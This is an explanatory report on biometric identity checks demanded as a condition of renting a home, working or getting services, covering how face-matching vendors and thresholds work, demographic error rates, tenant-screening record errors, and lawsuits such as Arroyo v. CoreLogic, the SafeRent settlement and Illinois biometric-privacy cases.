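# Biometric data collected as a condition of housing, work and services, and its use in AI

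## How an identity check by face or voice works

Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as the geometry of a face, a voiceprint or a fingerprint, that can identify a person. Landlords, employers, banks and websites collect them through remote identity checks meant to keep out impostors. The person being checked typically photographs a government ID and then records their own face with a phone. The checks produce large collections of face and document images from people who needed a home, a job or a service, and some companies use them to develop AI systems.

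The Markup's *Touring a Rental?* describes the checks a reporter went through while moving between US states. The reporter and a fiancé wanted to see 16 properties, most of them on self-guided tours with no agent present. For 12 of the 16, at least one of the two had to scan their face. They complied because listings seemed to be disappearing quickly. On platforms such as Rently and Invitation Homes, the renter uploads a photo of a driver's license or other government ID and then turns their head left and right in front of the phone's camera. Rently requires a second scan just before the renter enters the property, and tells landlords that this helps to stop thieves who steal appliances and scammers who pose as the landlord and collect money from would-be tenants.

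### Who takes part

The renter completes the check on a website, but several companies are involved. The landlord or rental platform, called the client, requires the check and hires a verification vendor to run it. Rently uses Plaid, a financial technology company. The rental manager Mynd used Onfido, which now belongs to the security company Entrust. Renters may have to read the fine print of a consent box to learn which vendor has their facial data. Persona, another vendor, describes itself as primarily a data processor, meaning that it handles the data on the client's behalf.

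Vendors hire other companies, called subprocessors, to store or process the data. Persona lists 17 outside companies as subprocessors. Amazon Web Services processes images as a required part of the service. Anthropic, OpenAI and Groqcloud do "data extraction and analysis", but only when the client's choice of services requires it. A listed company may receive data from a check, but the listing is not evidence that it trains models on that data.

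Vendors also compare what the renter types with records that others have compiled. These records can come from data brokers, which collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. According to Plaid's *Introduction to Identity Verification*, the company draws on voter and driver registration records, property records and credit bureau records. Recent immigrants and people aged 18 to 21 are less likely to pass this comparison, since fewer records about them exist.

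### From the camera to the result

The client chooses the steps. A full sequence at Plaid collects a phone number, name, address and date of birth, then photographs of the front and back of an ID, and finally a selfie. Software then converts the picture of the ID into text. Entrust does this with a vision-language model, a type of AI model that takes in images as well as words, according to its *AI Transparency Notice* of October 2025. Plaid compares the name and date of birth on the document with what the user typed, but does not verify other fields, such as the address. A US client can add a check against the motor vehicle records of participating states that includes height and eye color.

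The check then tests the document for forgery. Entrust uses a classifier, a model that estimates how likely it is that the image shows a genuine document. These tests are the weakest part of the check. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried seven of them on real Maryland and California IDs and on fakes from an investigators' lab. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the department's threshold, and four rejected too many real IDs. The system that rejected the fewest real IDs, 0.6 percent, accepted 13.8 percent of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97 percent of real IDs and still accepted over 10 percent of the fakes.

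A thief with a stolen license could hold a photo of its owner up to the camera, so vendors add a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Active checks require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks use an ordinary video or photo. Plaid samples several frames of a selfie video, and acknowledges that the single photo it accepts as a fallback fails significantly more often. DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems. Three of the active systems and only one of the passive systems stopped enough attacks to meet the agency's threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7 percent of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5 percent of real users. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3 percent of attacks,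 turned away 4.8 percent of real users, and took 23 seconds on average.

The vendor must also check that the selfie and the license show the same person. Software finds and aligns the face in each picture, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called the template, or embedding. Developers train the network to produce more similar lists for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people.

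A common way to compare two templates *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

s(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The software reports a match if s is at least some threshold T.

Real templates usually have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the license photo gives (2, 1, 2) and the renter's selfie gives (2, 2, 1). Each has length 3, the square root of 4 + 1 + 4. The products of matching entries add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and dividing by the product of the lengths, 3 × 3, gives a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.80, the renter passes. If a stranger who found the license takes a selfie that gives (2, −1, 2), the products add up to 4 − 1 + 4 = 7 and the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78, so the stranger fails.

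Products compute the score differently, so interpreting it requires knowing which algorithm produced it. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave them a score of 6803.72 and another gave 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. Two algorithms from 2014 failed on the same pair. NIST also warns against reading a similarity score as the probability that two images show the same person.

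The client then receives a result, which can be more or less detailed. Onfido told The Markup that Mynd saw only "pass/fail". Entrust returns "accept" or "consider" with a breakdown, and returns "accept" only if the text extraction, forgery tests, liveness check and face comparison all succeed. It advises clients to treat the result as a risk indicator, not a definitive finding. Its staff also review about 3 percent of checks, chosen at random, unless the client opts out. Plaid shows the client a risk score for each session and lets the client override a failed step or allow a retry. The client can also remove the final status screen, in which case the renter does not see whether they passed.

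### Errors, and who bears them

The face comparison can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate but increases the second. In the example above, a threshold of 0.90 would reject both the stranger and the real renter, while 0.75 would accept both. As Grother puts it, the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. A landlord who mostly fears fraud has reason to set it high, and the system will then reject more honest applicants.

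Good algorithms now make few errors of either kind. Grother shows that the algorithms of one developer, Rank One Computing, improved greatly in NIST's tests between 2017 and 2026. Grother also lists very poor pictures, long-term aging, children's faces and injuries as remaining causes of error. When DHS tested 16 products that match selfies to IDs, Paravision reported that its own entry had a false match rate below 0.01 percent and a false non-match rate below 0.08 percent, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

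Averages like these hide large differences between groups. Grother gives false match rates for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, using the same threshold for everybody. Among men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, about one in 16,000 comparisons between different people produced a match. The rate was one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish-born men. The pattern differs between algorithms, and some Chinese ones have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

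False matches and false non-matches also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm may give systematically higher scores to pairs of photographs from one group. This can happen when the training data includes too few pictures of that group. False non-matches depend heavily on the picture, and can result from poor lighting on dark skin, too much light on fair skin, or a camera at the wrong angle for someone very tall or very short.

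A false non-match can make an honest renter miss a viewing. A high false match rate for a group in a one-to-one comparison gives its members less protection against a thief who resembles them, though it locks nobody out. In the DHS test of the 16 selfie-matching products, the median system's false match rate rose 11-fold when impostors were demographically similar to the ID's owner, and only seven products kept that rate acceptable, according to Biometric Update. Ten systems met all of the department's main thresholds. Three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users, possibly because of how their makers had configured them.

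A complete check also fails more genuine users than the face comparison alone, since every step can reject them. If each of four steps independently rejected 3 percent of genuine users, then 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 percent, would fail the check. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), working with the US General Services Administration, had 3,991 people try five commercial products on their own phones between August 2023 and April 2024. Four products rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. One product rejected Black participants, and those with the darkest skin tones, more often than chance would explain, while the most accurate product showed no such gap for any group. The vendors may well have improved since then. Still, the study is better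 evidence of what a renter faces than a test of the matching algorithm on photographs already on file, because it includes the effects of bad light, old phones and user mistakes.

### One face against many

Everything so far concerns one-to-one comparison, in which the renter supplies both pictures. In a one-to-many search, software compares one template with a whole gallery of stored ones to find out who somebody is, or whether they have appeared before. Clearview AI, which searches a large database of photos, works in this way. Each extra face in the gallery is another chance of a false match. If the gallery holds N people, none of whom is the person in the search, the probability of at least one false match is

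1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison. When the result is small, it is close to N × FMR. Grother takes the case of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat, and with 10,000 visitors a day the casino gets about five false alarms daily. Some algorithms keep the rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, so the formula does not fit all of them.

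The Markup described the comparison in rental checks as typically one-to-one, which is correct for matching a selfie to a license, but some vendors also run a search. Plaid catalogs every face it captures from documents and selfies and compares it with faces submitted earlier by the same client's users, to catch a fraudster who reuses one face under several names. Plaid keeps each client's faces separate from those of other clients. For a client with 50,000 faces on file, a false match rate of one in a million would, by the formula above, link about one in 20 honest new users to someone else. A vendor can avoid this by raising the threshold for the search. The search still requires keeping some data from earlier applicants, so this fraud check is also a reason to retain biometric data.

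One-to-many errors have caused severe harm in policing, where the search looks for a suspect. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. These cases provide little evidence of how often a duplicate search goes wrong in a rental check.

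### Voices

In a voice check, software measures the strength of different frequencies in short slices of a recording, and a neural network condenses these measurements into a template called a voiceprint. The comparison against a threshold works as it does for faces. But a driver's license carries no sample of its owner's voice, so the person must first enroll by speaking, and a later match shows only that the same person is speaking again. Someone who enrolled under a false name will keep passing. Recordings and cloned voices pose the same problem as a printed photo does for a face check. NIST tests speaker recognition in a separate program, and the error rates given above for faces do not apply to voices.

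### Photo, template and model

After the check, a company may hold the photo, the template, and a model trained on many such photos. Deleting one of these does not delete the others. A company that deletes the template can compute a new one from the photo in moments, using any algorithm. If it keeps only the template, it can still recognize the person, but it needs software compatible with the algorithm that made the template.

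A trained model consists of numerical settings adjusted during training on many examples, and it normally holds no separate record of each person that an engineer could find and remove. By default, Entrust may use end users' data for training, and the client, rather than the end user, can opt out. If a renter's selfie was among the training examples, deleting it afterwards does not change the model. A promise to delete "biometric data" is therefore unclear until the company specifies which of these it covers.

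### Why people call such a transaction coercive

In everyday speech, a deal is coercive when one side controls something the other needs and sets a condition the other cannot negotiate. The renter's situation fits this definition, since none of the platforms that The Markup reviewed let people refuse the face scan and still take a self-guided tour. The renter does not choose the vendor, cannot negotiate its terms, and may lose the house to someone quicker while reading them. About one American in ten has no smartphone and could not comply even if willing. The companies say they have good reason to ask, and Mynd cited its duty to its investors to verify who enters a property, but a condition can be justified and still leave the renter little choice. The everyday meaning of coercion does not settle whether the renter's consent is invalid.

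## Scans and screening when renting a home

A renter may have to scan their face to tour a home, again to apply for it, and then every day to enter the building. Before signing a lease, the landlord usually buys a report on the renter that a tenant-screening company compiles from credit, court and eviction records. An honest renter can lose the home because face-matching software fails to recognize them or because the screening report contains another person's eviction.

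### Before the tour

Many property owners began requiring face scans during the pandemic to make self-guided tours less risky, and have kept them to reduce fraud and save staff time, according to The Markup. Its reporter needed a scan for 12 of 16 homes in 2024 and found that renters cannot easily tell beforehand which listings require one. Someone who requests a tour on Zillow is often sent to a separate booking site and learns of the scan only there. Some landlords use lockboxes with built-in face recognition, so the scan takes place at the property.

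The ID-check vendor Regula describes a scam that these scans are meant to stop. A fraudster signed up for a self-guided tour with basic details and got a one-time lockbox code. After a visitor had toured the home, the fraudster asked for $1,600 through a bitcoin machine and promised to email the lease. A check at sign-up makes this harder because the fraudster needs an ID that matches their face. A second scan at the door, such as Rently's (2023), makes it harder still. Rently compares a selfie taken at the property with the photos in the renter's account and checks that the phone is the one used to register. A victim using the fraudster's code would fail both checks.

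The scan can protect renters too. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union accepts that it may reduce risk, but asked The Markup at what point the burden on renters outweighs a "marginal decrease in risk". Answering that would require comparing thefts and scams at similar properties with and without scans.

Some platforms ask for more than a face image and an ID. Rently (2023) described a sign-up process in which renters also gave their Social Security numbers before a tour. LetHub's *How Renter ID Verification Works Before a Self-Showing, Step by Step* (2026) describes a process that scans the ID, matches it to a selfie and screens the renter's identity for fraud and watchlist hits. A renter who fails any of these checks gets no door code, whether the cause is a face-matching error or a watchlist hit, which may itself be a mistake about a name.

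### During the application

Renters who tour with an agent may still have to scan their face when they apply. Funnel Leasing, which sells leasing software to property managers, may ask for a selfie before it schedules a tour or as part of the rental application, according to its *Biometric Information Policy* (2026), in effect since March 12. In both cases, Plaid collects the selfie and compares it with the photo on the renter's ID. Plaid and its service providers store the images and the face template, and Funnel tells Plaid when to destroy the template.

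Funnel does not receive the template, but it can see the selfie, the information read from the ID and the result of the check. That is considerably more than the pass or fail that Mynd received from Onfido. Since a selfie is enough to make a new template, withholding the original from Funnel gives renters limited protection. (Funnel also trains models on recordings of leasing calls, a separate use of biometric data.)

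Other companies have built similar checks into their application software. MRI Software sends the renter's ID and selfie to the vendor IDScan.net for comparison. Morgan Properties' *ID Verification Using the RENTCafé Online Leasing Workflow* shows applicants how to photograph both sides of a driver's license and then take a selfie. SingleKey offers landlords a selfie check and a comparison of names and birth dates as part of its tenant-screening report. These descriptions don't show how many landlords require the checks.

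A rental business can verify identity without requiring face recognition. Airbnb, which arranges short stays, may ask users for an ID and a selfie but describes face recognition as optional. A landlord renting out a home for a year has more at stake, but a long lease leaves more time for a person to inspect the ID.

### Who cannot complete a scan

The scan excludes some people before any software analyzes their face. Roughly one in ten Americans has no smartphone. About 20 percent of US households had no internet connection in 2023, according to Department of Commerce figures cited by The Markup. The two groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added. Stanley also mentions people in areas with poor coverage and older people who struggle with the technology. Anyone without a government photo ID fails at the first step, and Rently's request for a Social Security number was another obstacle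 for people who have none.

Vendors' published error rates would not include these renters, because those rates count only people who attempted a scan. A landlord could send an employee to show these renters the home, but self-guided tours save money because no employee has to be there.

### The landlords' case

A landlord who rents to an impostor may lose months of rent and have to evict someone whose real name is unknown. Screening software can help detect false names, Social Security numbers and birth dates, and fake documents such as pay stubs, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Industry associations told GAO that renters' payment and credit histories help owners find applicants who are likely to pay.

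In *How AI Is Making Rental Application Fraud Harder to Catch, with Docuverus* (Cohen, 2026), a podcast for the trade publication Commercial Observer, the chief executive of Docuverus discusses why 93 percent of housing providers face fraud and how AI-generated documents escape detection. Docuverus sells fraud detection, so it gains if landlords find the figure alarming. The figure is a share of providers, so it doesn't imply that a large share of applicants lie. A company that receives 10,000 applications a year counts as facing fraud whether it finds one fake pay stub or a thousand.

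General figures on rental application fraud don't show how much of it a face scan would catch. A selfie check can expose someone who applies with a stolen license, but not someone who uses their own license and a forged pay stub, because the face matches the ID. To justify compulsory scans, a landlord would need figures on impersonation in particular.

### Face recognition at the building door

Some landlords continue to scan residents after they move in. GAO describes systems in which a camera at the entrance compares a resident's face with stored images and unlocks the door if it finds a match. If the resident presents only their face, this is a one-to-many search. The system can let a stranger in by wrongly matching them to a stored image, or lock residents out of their own building by failing to recognize them.

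Even a low error rate matters when people use the system every day. Suppose 500 residents each enter twice a day, and the system fails to recognize them 0.5 percent of the time. It will refuse 500 × 2 × 0.005 = 5 legitimate entries a day, or between three and four per resident each year. If the error rate is several times higher for one group, its members will be locked out far more often than their neighbors. Advocacy groups raised this concern with GAO, particularly about Black women. The systems' manufacturers attributed errors partly to facial expressions, covered faces and outdated images in the database.

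GAO interviewed ten public housing agencies, the local bodies that run subsidized housing, and all ten said face recognition can improve safety. They hoped it would keep out people who enter buildings to commit crimes. But GAO chose the agencies partly for their use of face recognition, so they do not represent the roughly 3,300 agencies nationwide. Their statements are also opinions rather than measurements of crime.

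Six of the ten agencies wanted to know what counts as adequate consent. They asked whether a sign in the lobby is enough, whether they need written permission before adding a resident's face to the database, and what to do if a resident refuses. Five wanted guidance on managing the data, including how long to keep former residents' images. Advocacy groups feared that landlords would share the data with police or use it to fine or evict residents.

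The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which funds these agencies, advised them in a September 2023 letter to balance security against residents' privacy. GAO found the letter too general and recommended that HUD issue written direction on permitted uses, consent, accuracy and data management. HUD officials said they had no plans to do so because they wanted to preserve the agencies' autonomy and would first have to survey all of them. GAO disagreed that a survey was necessary. About 970,000 households lived in public housing in May 2025.

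Residents can sometimes stop such a system. In 2018 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex of about 700 apartments in Brooklyn, asked New York State's housing agency for permission to install face recognition at the entrances. More than 130 tenants filed an objection in 2019, and the landlord dropped the plan later that year. These tenants were in a much stronger position than someone booking a tour. They already had leases, they could organize with their neighbors, and the landlord needed the state's approval.

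### How a screening report finds a renter's records

Tenant screening companies take an applicant's name, birth date and address and search for records that seem to belong to the same person, which does not require a face scan. According to GAO, screening reports can include credit, criminal, eviction, employment and rental payment histories. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which helped bring a lawsuit against RentGrow, a large screening company, says on its case page *NACA v. RentGrow* that the company uses public records, the three major credit bureaus and data brokers such as LexisNexis.

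Tenant screening can match an applicant to a stranger's record because many people share a name. Suppose a database has criminal or eviction records for 1,000 people who share the name of an applicant with a clean history, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. A search by name alone returns all 1,000. Adding the year of birth leaves about 1,000 / 50 = 20 people. Adding the full date leaves an average of 1,000 / (50 × 365), or about 0.05, so about one applicant in 19 with that name would still match a stranger's record. The risk is close to zero for someone with a rare name.

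The company may not be able to use the full date, because some records lack one or contain a typing error, so it must decide whether to accept a partial match. Requiring the same address would remove many false matches, but it would also miss the applicant's own records from previous homes. The threshold in face matching involves the same trade-off. A landlord is likely to notice that the report missed an eviction once the tenant stops paying, but never learns that a report wrongly included one, because the landlord has already rejected the applicant.

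In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an advisory opinion stating that the crudest version of this method, matching by first and last name alone, does not meet the legal standard of accuracy. The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, according to GAO. The withdrawal did not change the statute, so a court can still reach the same conclusion, but companies no longer face a written opinion from the regulator against the practice.

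Nobody knows how often tenant screening reports are wrong. The CFPB received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. These figures don't give an error rate, because people who receive an accurate report rarely complain. *AI + Tenant Screening*, a brief by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, refers to hundreds of federal lawsuits over reports that assigned applicants the records of people with similar names. The lawsuits confirm that the problem recurs, but they don't give an error rate either.

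### Face errors and record errors

Discussions of rental technology often fail to distinguish these two kinds of error. The Markup quotes Mark Mailman, a consumer lawyer, on cases in which tenant screening confused someone with a sex offender, and attributes the confusion to a mistaken face match. Most of the article describes a one-to-one selfie check, which could not cause this error because it involves no sex offender's photo. The error requires either a one-to-many search through photos of offenders or a record match on a similar name, which doesn't use faces.

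The remedies also differ. More diverse training data and better cameras reduce face-matching errors, but they don't correct a screening report that lists a namesake's conviction. A selfie check can confirm that an applicant is the Maria Garcia on the license, but not that the eviction in the database is hers. The check can help indirectly, because the license supplies a reliable birth date for the record search.

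### Wrong or incomplete records

A report can also mislead when the company has identified the right person. In October 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the CFPB sued TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions and its parent, the credit bureau Trans Union. The agencies alleged that the subsidiary did too little to check the eviction records it bought from LexisNexis. Until April 2021 it often listed developments in one eviction case as separate events, so a renter with one case appeared to have several. It reported eviction filings without adding that courts had dismissed the cases, sometimes years earlier. It labeled the sum a landlord had demanded as the "Judgment Amount", as if a court had awarded it. The agencies also accused it of lacking procedures to keep out sealed records.

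The companies settled for $15 million, with $11 million to compensate consumers and $4 million as a penalty, under a court order of October 18, 2023, according to CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*. The order also required them to improve how they check eviction records and to disclose which vendors supplied those records. TransUnion said in a statement quoted in WTOP's *TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks* (2023) that it had already changed how it reports evictions, and that the settlement reflected the agencies' "evolving regulatory objectives".

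EPIC, the National Association of Consumer Advocates and a law firm sued RentGrow in October 2024 under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. They allege that RentGrow does not vet the data it buys, does not monitor its reports for errors or bias, and misleads landlords and renters about the reports' reliability. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. RentGrow has screened applicants for the District's public housing and voucher programs since 2018, so an error can affect people with few alternatives.

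In November 2025 the judge refused RentGrow's request to dismiss the case. The judge found that NACA can sue on behalf of the public without naming an injured renter, that the law covers RentGrow even though it sells to landlords, and that federal credit-reporting law does not displace the claims. But the judge dismissed RentGrow's parent company, Yardi, on jurisdictional grounds. The case can now proceed to an exchange of evidence, which may reveal how RentGrow matches records.

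### The Arroyo case

The best-known lawsuit over criminal screening involved a record that the screening company had matched to the right person. Carmen Arroyo lived in a Connecticut apartment building managed by WinnResidential. In 2016 she applied to move to a larger apartment there with her son Mikhail, who had suffered a traumatic brain injury in an accident. WinnResidential ran his details through CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential rejected him.

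CrimSAFE searches records from more than 800 jurisdictions and filters them by criteria the landlord sets, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The landlord chooses which types of offense matter, whether to include charges as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. WinnResidential set the program to hide the details from staff in the building because it feared that leasing commissions would influence their decisions. The leasing agent therefore saw that a record existed but not what it was. The report included advice to the landlord to verify that the record applied to the applicant, but the agent simply told Arroyo that her son's application had failed.

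The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Arroyo learned this only in December 2016, eight months after the refusal, and heard in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, after she had filed a discrimination complaint. His lawyers at Cohen Milstein write in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* that he spent about a year longer in a nursing home than necessary. According to the court, the charge was still pending at the time of the refusal, although the Leadership Conference's brief suggests that it had already been dismissed, which would make the report outdated.

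Arroyo and a housing group sued CoreLogic in 2018 under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in renting. They relied on disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. They argued that refusing everyone with a criminal record excludes more Black and Hispanic applicants. CoreLogic replied that landlords make the decisions.

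In February 2026 the appeals court ruled for CoreLogic. It held that the act can apply to companies that are not landlords, but that CoreLogic had not directly caused this refusal, because WinnResidential had chosen the criteria, decided who saw the details and rejected the application. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out charges that never led to a conviction. The court answered that federal law permits companies to report such charges for seven years, and that foreseeable harm is not enough for liability. It also dismissed the housing group's claim, because an organization cannot acquire the right to sue by spending money to oppose a company's conduct.

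WinnResidential had told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The landlord and the screening company each placed responsibility on the other. The court resolved this by asking who had the power to decide. That test is clear, but it gives applicants little help when a landlord has that power and its staff treat the report as the decision.

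### The SafeRent settlement

A score can leave even less of the decision to the landlord. According to GAO, some screening tools use machine learning to predict from past applicants' data whether a renter will be reliable, and present the result as a number or a recommendation. Advocacy groups told GAO that landlords may not see which data produced the result or how much each item counted, which makes errors hard to find.

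Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021. She learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The service included a score from SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Louis sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

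Louis and other applicants sued in 2022. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to housing, and did not account for housing vouchers. Vouchers cover more than 73 percent of the rent on average, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*. For an apartment at $2,000 a month, the housing authority would pay about $1,460 directly to the landlord, and the tenant would owe about $540. A score that leaves out the voucher therefore measures the tenant's ability to pay almost four times what they will owe. The lawyers also cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers to explain why the effect differed by race.

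SafeRent, like CoreLogic before it, argued that landlords made the final decision. In July 2023 the judge allowed the Fair Housing Act claims to proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that property owners relied solely on the score. The outcome differed from that of the Arroyo case partly because a judge must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, whereas Arroyo lost after a trial. The products also differed, since WinnResidential could change its CrimSAFE settings, while landlords could not adjust the SafeRent score to account for a voucher. The Arroyo ruling may therefore protect companies that sell configurable filters better than those that sell a fixed score.

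SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, with final approval on November 20, 2024, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The company admitted no fault and said it still believed its scores complied with the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) includes among the beneficiaries Black and Hispanic voucher holders in the state who had been denied housing because of their score since May 2020. For five years, landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). An outside party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score that SafeRent develops. Louis found another apartment, which cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area.

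Applicants who bring similar cases can expect less federal support. The Justice Department and HUD had backed the plaintiffs against both SafeRent and CoreLogic, but an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. By February 2025, HUD had also removed its 2024 tenant-screening guidance from its website, though it told GAO that the guidance remained in effect.

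### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives an applicant

The main federal protection against false reports is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It requires a screening company to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Because the duty concerns procedures, a false report does not by itself prove a violation. The act also generally bars companies from reporting criminal charges that are more than seven years old and did not lead to a conviction, but it sets no such limit for convictions.

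A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report must tell them so. The applicant can then ask the screening company for their file and its sources, and can dispute errors. A company that willfully violates the act may owe statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that the applicant can recover without proving a loss.

These rights can fail in practice, as the Arroyos' case shows. WinnResidential sent a letter explaining the refusal, but it never reached them. When Carmen Arroyo asked CoreLogic for the file, the company told her she needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, who lacked the capacity to grant one. She had a court certificate making her his conservator, but her copy did not show the required seal. The trial court awarded $1,000 in statutory damages, plus punitive damages, for the months in which CoreLogic had demanded a document she could not get. The appeals court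 reversed this award too, because she had never supplied a valid certificate, even after CoreLogic asked for one.

Disputing a RentGrow screening report can take up to 30 days, according to EPIC, and the apartment may be gone by then. If it is, a correction helps only with later applications. One screening company told GAO that it lets renters review their information and send the landlord comments before they apply. This would catch many errors while the home is still available, if renters know about it.

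## Scans required for work and for services

Employers, gig platforms and public agencies require scans much like those landlords require, sometimes from the same vendors. A renter who refuses can still apply for other homes, but a worker who refuses may lose a job they already hold, and someone claiming unemployment benefits has nowhere else to apply.

### Time clocks

A biometric time clock scans a worker's finger or face at the start and end of each shift and compares it with a template made at enrollment. Employers use these clocks to stop people from clocking in for absent colleagues, which a card or PIN can't prevent. Workers can hardly avoid the clock, since it also records the hours they get paid for. Someone who works five days a week for 50 weeks is scanned 500 times a year. The number matters in Illinois because of a long dispute over whether each repeated scan adds to the damages.

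Much of the evidence on these clocks comes from lawsuits under that state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The law requires private companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data, and lets individuals sue companies that don't. More than 700 employees of the car rental company Enterprise alleged that it made them scan their fingerprints at the start and end of work without their consent, according to Biometric Update's *Pharmacy, Apple still on the BIPA hook. Car renter Enterprises settling*. Enterprise prepared to settle for about $505,000, which is at most about $720 per worker before legal fees.

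Speedway settled a similar case for $12.1 million, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). The company had argued that its clocks read only part of each fingerprint, so the law did not cover them. A federal court rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the workers sue as a group. Since few places let workers sue over such clocks, the Illinois cases are a poor guide to how common the clocks are elsewhere, or to how many employers would accept a PIN from a worker who objects.

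Truck drivers may be scanned all day. Lytx sells cameras that film drivers inside the cab, and drivers alleged that the cameras scanned their face geometry without adequate notice or consent. A federal judge approved a $4.25 million settlement in July 2025, according to Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025). According to an earlier complaint, reported in Biometric Update's *Mitek accused of biometric data privacy violations*, 4,000 American fleets used Lytx's technology.

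People who give blood plasma, often for the money, have also had their fingerprints scanned. BioLife agreed to pay $6 million over claims that it took donors' prints without the required disclosures and consent. Biometric Update reports that people who donated before BioLife updated its consent forms in March 2020 could expect $500 to $800 each, while those who donated only after the update could expect $53 to $88. The new forms reduced the expected payment by roughly nine-tenths, but they gave donors who needed the money no new way to avoid the scan.

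### Selfie checks of drivers and couriers

Uber verifies the identity of drivers and couriers before they start and repeatedly while they work. New workers supply a photo ID, a Social Security number and a profile photo that matches the ID. Once they are working, according to Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025), the app asks for selfies at unpredictable times and compares them with the profile photo. If they don't match, Uber blocks the account temporarily and may close it after a review. Signs of account sharing, such as several devices linked to one account, can trigger more frequent checks. In 2025 Uber also asked all active US drivers and couriers to verify their identity again, but didn't say how many there were.

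These checks protect passengers by helping confirm that the driver is the person who passed the background check. But the more often drivers are checked, the more likely they are to be wrongly rejected at least once. If the software wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of genuine selfies and a driver takes 100 a year, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, so the same drivers would be blocked repeatedly while many would never be blocked.

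Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* lists poor lighting and an outdated profile photo among the common reasons for failing a scan. Drivers in Colorado have 30 days to appeal a deactivation, and Uber normally answers within 14 days. A driver who takes in $800 a week would lose $1,600 in takings by waiting the full two weeks, even if the appeal succeeds. State law makes the Colorado policy enforceable as part of the driver's contract. Drivers elsewhere in the US can also request a review, but Uber's national description of the process gives no deadline.

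Drivers have disputed whether such reviews work. Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing* reports that some drivers said they lost their accounts over failed selfies, could not pay rent as a result, and had no way to appeal a software error. In the UK, a Black former driver took legal action after the software allegedly failed to recognize him, and his union counted at least 35 others who had lost standing with Uber over alleged mistakes. IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software* reports that Uber called the claims "completely unfounded" and said drivers could choose verification by at least two human experts. Drivers who choose human review instead of the software still have to submit a selfie.

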